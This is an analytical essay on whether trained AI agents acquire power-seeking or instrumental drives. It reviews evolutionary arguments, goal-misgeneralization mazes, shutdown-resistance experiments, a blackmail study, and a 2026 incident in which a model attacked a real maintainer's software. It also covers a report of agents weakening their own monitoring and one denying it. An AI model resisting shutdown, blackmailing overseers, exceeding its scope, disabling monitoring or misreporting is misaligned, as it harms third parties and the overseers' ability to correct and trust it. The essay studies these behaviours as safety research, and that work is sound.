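A reader commenting on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that faithfully copying human values into AI would not be safe, because those values include ambition, hierarchy and dominance. The reader is more hopeful about treating training as artificial selection, which need not copy those values.

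Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model can learn to imitate people without becoming like them. A system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and can predict friendly behaviour without being friendly. They compare the model to someone shut in a box who has to predict conversations between aliens. By the same reasoning, a model can write a convincing speech for a dictator without wanting to rule.

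The distinction between playing a role and having a broad instrumental drive matters less once the model can act. Suppose a company gives an agent the role of a ruthless executive and control of a bank account. If the agent does whatever such an executive would do, it may buy out competitors and resist losing its position, whether or not it has such a drive. The main difference is that an agent that is only playing a role should stop when the role changes, whereas one with the drive would keep seeking power in other roles.

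Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, examines the argument quoted in Lockwood's notes, that sufficiently intelligent and agentic AI systems will tend to maximize power and so seize control of the world, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks this argument wrongly assumes that an AI must pursue one narrow goal consistently. He says that models inherit many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they learn from. He still regards power-seeking as a real risk, but not as an inevitable result of intelligence.

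Reactions to Amodei's essay were mixed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called it good in many respects but found major problems. Yudkowsky, in a reply quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the essay, said that even an AI that maximizes paperclips is not "monomaniacally" focused on them.

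An agent with a hundred different goals may find money useful for most of them, so the number of goals does not settle whether it will seek resources. Thorstad refrains from robbing a bank because some of his values oppose it, not because he has many. Motives copied from people will restrain an AI only if they include such scruples and the scruples are strong enough.

Other critics say Amodei underrates how useful power is. They argue that its usefulness is a fact about markets, biology and conflict, and doesn't depend on an AI's personality. A defender of Amodei can reply that a programming agent may understand that seizing more computers would make it more likely to finish its program, and still just write the program. Training has shaped it to write code, not to do whatever makes the code most likely to exist.

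Both views are coherent, and they suggest that rewarding familiar steps in familiar tasks should mostly produce skilled habits. Rewarding any plan that works, over long and varied tasks, should produce more agents that notice and use the advantages of power. Human text can add to the effect of either kind of training by supplying examples of ambition, but it also contains examples of people keeping promises, obeying laws and being content with little. Its overall effect therefore depends partly on which examples later training reinforces.

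### Domestication or natural selection

Even if training differs from natural selection, competition between AI systems might subject them to it. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes this argument using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three because companies develop many different models, build new ones from old ones, and copy the designs that succeed.

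Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so its owner may make more money and run more copies. An agent deeply involved in a firm's daily work is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to stay in use. Competition could therefore spread a drive for power that no developer wanted.

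In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions also apply to dog breeding, and that breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. An animal population counts as domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. On this view, AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

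*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a similar revision to Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison. The breeding analogy accounts for the designer's aims, but breeding doesn't guarantee good results. Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have bred some dogs for fighting, and an army might develop AI systems to be as lethal as possible.

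They also argue that market competition differs from blind selection. The competitive airline and nuclear power industries became safer, partly because of regulation. Airline customers care about safety, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Buyers could likewise refuse to use an AI that seeks power.

The airline comparison works best when a danger is visible and customers hold the seller responsible. A plane crash is obvious, but an agent that collects slightly more access than it needs might seem unusually helpful for years. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor can, and that its developers understand its workings less well. They answer the second point by noting that breeders improved crops and animals long before anyone knew about DNA. Yet they also mention that potato breeders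 sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident, which suggests that selecting for visible traits may also produce a harmful one that goes unnoticed.

An AI that understood how developers choose between models might also hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which natural selection was supposed to explain. Their objection weakens Hendrycks's explanation, but the danger remains, because the AI could have become selfish through training on human text or by learning that power is useful.

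Boudry and Friederich give good reason to doubt that AI systems will evolve something like an inherited desire for dominance. They deliberately leave out instrumental convergence, so their argument does not cover an agent that works out for itself that control would help with its task. In a popular article with the same title, Boudry (2025) says it is crucial whether a superintelligent computer evolved by natural selection. That gives natural selection too much weight, because control can help an agent achieve its goals whatever process produced the agent.

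Boudry and Friederich use "going feral" to describe AI systems copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time. Both sides expect that selection would then favour self-preservation and dominance. But Boudry and Friederich think highly intelligent systems might instead plan their own development, which would not be blind selection. The dispute is therefore mainly about who will control copying, and whether the people who control it can see which traits they are spreading.

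### When rewarding results creates a want for means

Even if developers reward an agent only for finished work, it might come to want resources for their own sake. In Samuelson and Swinkels's foresight model, a built-in want is useful when an individual misjudges the value of something in close decisions. We can ask when the same would be true of a trained agent.

An agent that repairs software might be able to get wider access to the company's computers before it starts. Suppose the access would raise its chance of success by 10 percentage points, and the time spent getting it would lower that chance by 5. If the agent expects the access to add only 2 points, it doesn't seek it and misses a net gain of 5 points.

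Training could fix this mistake by correcting the agent's estimate from 2 to 10, or by leaving it at 2 and adding an attraction to access worth another 8. Either agent would take the access and get the same score, so the developers could not tell them apart from their results.

Suppose both agents then move to a company where wider access adds nothing. The agent with the better estimate sees no benefit and starts work. The other also expects no benefit but is still drawn to the access as if it were worth 8 points, so it takes the access and loses 5 points. It now wants a means for its own sake, although nobody ever rewarded it just for having access.

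Two facts about training make this less likely than it was in evolution. First, Samuelson and Swinkels expect selection to improve desires more easily than beliefs, but gradient descent can change either, since it adjusts the whole network. Second, our ancestors probably had desires long before they understood much about the world, whereas a language model learns a great deal from text before it gets any reward for completing tasks, so it may already know what wider access is good for.

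The attraction could still develop where the benefits of a means are delayed or hard to predict, and it could persist after the agent got better at predicting them. Suppose the agent acquires the 8-point attraction early in training and later learns that access is worth 10 points. It now acts as if access were worth 18. It chooses wrongly only when getting access means giving up between 10 and 18 points. If such tasks are rare in training, the attraction hardly lowers the agent's average score, and training puts little pressure on the agent to lose it.

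Reinforcement learning can also preserve a useless habit. In its simplest form, a high score for a finished task strengthens all the actions that came before it, including those that didn't help. Over many runs, the algorithm can separate useful actions from useless ones by comparing runs with and without them. But if the agent starts nearly every run by getting wider access, the algorithm has few runs without that step for comparison. Pope notes that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. The habit could therefore spread to new kinds of access that the agent has never needed.

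Developers can reduce the risk by including many tasks in which the agent can gain access to a tempting resource, but doing so is useless and lowers its score. An agent that wants access only for its results will learn to leave the resource alone in these tasks, while one that is attracted to access itself will lose points until training weakens the attraction. The tasks have to cover many kinds of resource, because an agent might otherwise learn to avoid only the kind of access that the developers tested.

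More training on results is not a complete solution. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes how continued reward shapes an agent's motives to approximate future reward ever more closely. This should gradually remove wants that don't lead to reward. But if it goes too far, the agent may exploit mistakes in the reward, for example by kidnapping people's families to force them to rate it highly. Such an agent would have a strong reason to seek power over anyone who could lower its score, even though it would not want power for its own sake.

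## What experiments with trained agents show

Training might therefore leave an agent wanting a means to an end that it no longer needs. Researchers have looked for this in small game-playing programs and, more recently, in language models that act as agents. An agent can come to pursue a resource in several ways, as people can with money. It may repeat a habit that earned reward in training, copy what people do in the texts it learned from, or work out that the resource would help. The behaviour would count as a broad instrumental drive only if it also appeared across unrelated tasks.

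### An agent that collected too many keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to move through mazes containing keys and chests. Each key opened one chest, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. They then put the agent, without further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

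In this setting, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The detours lowered its score, because later reward counted for less. Occasionally it headed for the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them.

The training mazes could not have prevented the agent from learning to pursue keys instead of chests, because both goals earned the same reward. In a maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, an agent that pursues chests has to pick up every key, and an agent that pursues keys also picks up every key and opens chests along the way. Both open five chests. The two agents behave differently only where keys are plentiful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a later study with the same kind of maze, reports that most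 levels with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly distinguish the two goals, while most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests do distinguish them.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys because it came across them more often than it opened chests. They compare this to human evolution, and cite earlier work showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they are trained on a substitute for it. Samuelson and Swinkels use the same logic in their model of inborn wants. The agent seems to have pursued keys, which were only a means, beyond any use it had for them, much as a miser pursues money.

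"Wanting" may be too strong a word, however. The agents had two learned parts, one that chose moves and one that estimated how much reward was still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the two in another game, in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They then let the agent pass through the end wall, and it ran through all 114 times it got there, even though its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. Acting against its own estimate looks more like a habit than a plan. The researchers do not report the same comparison for the key collector, so it may have worked differently.

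More varied training reduced the problem. In the coin game, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case with apples, monsters and shields. Each shield protects the agent from one monster and is destroyed along with that monster, so shields are useless once the monsters are gone. In games of 200 steps, an agent trained on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. An agent trained on 100-step games, which had met situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

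These experiments show that an agent rewarded for outcomes can learn to pursue a means to them and keep pursuing it after it stops being useful. They also support the idea that developers can weaken this tendency by including training tasks in which the means is useless. But keys and shields each have only one use in one game, and give the agent no power over anything else.

Thorstad adds that such simple systems tell us little about language models. The maze agent had seen only mazes, while a language model has learned from text on nearly every subject and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. GPT-4o rejected the strategy as inefficient when Thorstad suggested it. This is a good reason not to expect a current model to hoard keys in the same game. But like GPT-4o's answer about curing cancer, it shows little about how a model would act during a long task.

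### Shutdown in the middle of a task

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, which tested whether language models would let a user switch them off. Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

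Thorstad does not find the models' resistance to shutdown surprising, because they had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He finds it more surprising that instructions did not always help. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the prompt explained that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, but it fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

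Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explain the behaviour. The models had to finish the problems and also accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first and told the models how to comply, all three models they tested complied every time. The models complied even when the prompt said that a newer model would replace them, when a desire to survive should have had the most effect. All three also complied in another version, where the shutdown request came only after the model had handed in its answers.

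A participant in a course project published by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated part of this work with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 runs in Palisade's work. With instructions modelled on those of Rajamanoharan and Nanda, the model never resisted in another 100 runs, but a sample that small could easily miss a tendency that appears in one or two runs in a hundred.

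The most natural explanation is that the models resisted shutdown to finish the maths problems. They stopped resisting once the instructions clearly ranked shutdown above the task, or once there was no task left to finish. They may have had another reason to keep running and obeyed the instructions anyway, but the experiment gives little reason to think that they valued survival for its own sake.

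Thorstad also points out that this is one study of one task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Whether they do depends on which instructions are typical. With the original instructions, three models resisted nearly every time, and users will often forget to say what should happen if their wishes conflict.

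Whether an agent resists shutdown to finish a task or because it wants to survive affects the remedy. A clear instruction can remove resistance that comes from the task, but it may not remove resistance that comes from a goal the agent brings to every task. One could also argue that the distinction otherwise hardly matters, because an agent that concludes in each task that shutdown would stop it from finishing will resist in many tasks without any lasting desire to survive. If this happened across enough different tasks, it would meet the definition of a broad instrumental drive.

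### Resistance without a task to protect

In another experiment from 2025, which Thorstad also describes, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails. In the emails, a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The aim of finishing a task does not easily explain the blackmail, because most of the models tested also resorted to it in a version of the experiment that gave them no particular goal. In that version, the emails said that the model's replacement would have the same priorities. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others distrusted the claim about the replacement, and some stated that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, bad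 reasoning and suspicion of the setup, but could not tell how much each contributed.

Another possibility is that the model was imitating fiction. Stories often feature a threatened employee who knows a compromising secret about the boss, and a model that has learned from such stories may continue the scene as they do. The experiment was not designed to test this, but researchers could do so by keeping the threat of shutdown and changing the details that make the scene resemble a story.

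Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running. The models may have copied this from human writing, in which people protect their relatives and sometimes strangers. The researchers also considered a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity", as explanations. A model's concern for its own survival would not obviously lead it to protect another model, so imitation is a plausible explanation. To confirm it, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without examples of people protecting others.

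### The motive in the Mythos 5 incident

The clearest evidence about motive comes from an unplanned incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise.

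In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer and the internet connection were real. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer.

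With about four pieces of added evidence, the model's answers were more likely than not to state that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 pieces, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

A simple misunderstanding therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because correcting it often did not stop the attack. Mythos 5 also often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model used 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more often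 than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. It also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, though the evidence did not support this.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but say this is hard to establish. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes this incident and three earlier ones to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On this account, control over someone else's software was a way to get the protected data.

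This looks like reasoning from means to ends, because the model had to find a new route to its target and plan several steps ahead. Habit may also have contributed. If training had often rewarded the model for getting past obstacles, it might keep going regardless of what it would say about the harm if asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make the model behave well may have affected its answers to direct questions more than its conduct in long, difficult tasks. They could not test this without more information about how Anthropic trained the model.

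The gap between what models say and what they do also weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's sensible replies. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5. When the models were asked a simpler question, whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three of them.

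### How widely the behaviour appears

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. The model started each exercise from a summary of failed attempts to solve it. They recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
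|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The behaviour therefore occurs in models from more than one company. A low rate does not always indicate restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but it mainly cited practical barriers as the reason, and it often attacked when the researchers started it from the edited summaries of the original incident. It might also attack in other exercises where doing so is easier.

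The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers cannot say whether the improvement came from better motives or from recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra's behavior is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it reasoned that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real exercise.

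All 100 scenarios were security exercises, in which the goal is to gain access to other computers. A model that goes after the wrong computer is doing something close to what the exercise asks for. A tendency that appears only in these exercises could be a habit or plan specific to such work. Evidence for a broad drive would have to come from tasks such as translation or bookkeeping. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their results do not show whether the behaviour extends to other situations.

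Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, including transcripts from training environments and from many evaluations unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The scan found the four incidents the company already knew of and no others as severe. All four occurred in security exercises built by the same partner, where the models had been told they had no internet access.

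The scan's results suggest that severe cases are rare and limited to one kind of task, at least among the agents Anthropic runs itself. The scan was not designed to find milder behaviour, such as an agent collecting more permissions than it needs within a company's own systems. Each instance would do little harm, but this behaviour would be better evidence of a general attraction to resources than a single dramatic attack.

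In October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them later denied it. OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Less monitoring would be useful to an agent with almost any goal, including one that only wanted to finish its current task, so the cases do not show what motivated the agents.

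### Finishing a task and gaining lasting power

An agent shows task persistence when it removes obstacles to its present task, even by harmful means, and stops when the task is done, as when a programmer uses a colleague's password to meet a deadline. It seeks lasting power when it gains or keeps something the present task does not need because it could be useful afterwards, as when the programmer writes the password down in case they need it next year.

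Most of the evidence so far fits task persistence. The models that resisted shutdown during the maths problems accepted it once they finished, and Mythos 5 seems to have attacked the maintainer to complete its exercise. The blackmail cases fit less well, because some models resisted replacement without a particular goal to protect. But defending a position is different from seeking a new one, and none of these experiments offered the agent something that would be useful only later.

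Persistence can be as dangerous as a desire for power. It makes no difference to the maintainer why the code was malicious. A persistent agent may also leave its extra access in place when it finishes, and so gain lasting power it never sought.

The distinction is also less clear in long tasks, such as running a company, where accumulating money and influence is part of the job. If people give agents open-ended tasks, ordinary persistence could produce much of the behavior that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

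### An experiment to tell them apart

Researchers could separate the two by offering agents a resource that is useless for the present task, and varying whether it could help later. Suppose an agent has to check 50 invoices in a simulated company and can request extra computing time, which doesn't help with the task. The request uses a few of the agent's limited steps, which slightly lowers its expected score. The researchers tell the agent that only the invoices count and that it is free to request the computing time or not. These instructions avoid the problem in the shutdown studies, where the agent had to guess which instruction took priority.

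In one version, the company deletes everything at the end and the agent has no further work. In another, the agent keeps the computing time and may later get tasks for which it would be useful. In a third, the agent is offered something it is unlikely to have encountered in training, such as water rights in an imaginary village, and is told what it could use them for later. The explanations of the agent's behaviour predict different results.

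| Source of the behaviour | Familiar resource, no later use | Familiar resource, possible later use | Unfamiliar resource, possible later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence at the present task | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Learned habit | Takes it | Takes it | Mostly leaves it |
| Imitation of people | Depends on the role | Depends on the role | Depends on the role |
| Reasoning about later usefulness | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |

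To test for imitation, researchers could describe the agent as a junior clerk in some runs and an ambitious manager in others, while keeping the resource equally useful. They would also need a version in which the resource helps with the current task. If an agent ignores the resource in that version, it may not have understood the offer, and its restraint elsewhere would mean little. Offering a worthless object that takes the same effort to get would show how often agents pick things up for no reason.

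Suppose an agent takes the computing time in 14% of runs when the time has no later use and in 40% when it might have one. The difference of 26 percentage points would measure how much later usefulness matters to the agent. With 400 independent runs of each version, the margin of error would be about six points. But we would learn little about other work from 400 runs in the same invoice office. A better test would use 40 unrelated settings, such as translation, laboratory planning and scheduling, with ten runs of each version in every setting. A broad drive should appear in most of them, while very high rates in only a few would suggest narrower habits.

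An agent might also collect computing time because it expects the company to want its later tasks done well, as a careful human employee might. Researchers could test for this by adding runs in which a different agent will do the later work and can use the computing time only if the first agent leaves it in a common pool. An agent that wants to help the company should leave it there, while one that wants to control the resource would try to keep it. At the end of every run, the company could also ask for the resource back, to see whether the agent gives it up as readily as the models in the maths experiment accepted shutdown after handing in their answers.

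The same experiment could show whether a habit of taking resources comes from training or from reasoning. Researchers could train some copies of a model on tasks where extra computing time is always useful, and other copies on tasks where it is often useless. If only the first group keeps taking extra time when it is useless, training on those tasks produced the habit, as in the maze with too few keys. If both groups take unfamiliar resources whenever those could help later, reasoning is the more likely source.

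The main obstacle is that models can recognize a test. An agent that suspects it is being tested for power-seeking may leave the resource alone for that reason. Small stakes and dull settings should arouse less suspicion than a threatened shutdown or a secret affair. Researchers could also read the agent's reasoning and ask it afterwards what it thought the task was for, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, and report separately the runs in which it suspected a test. If it suspected a test in most runs, a low rate of taking the resource would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real work.
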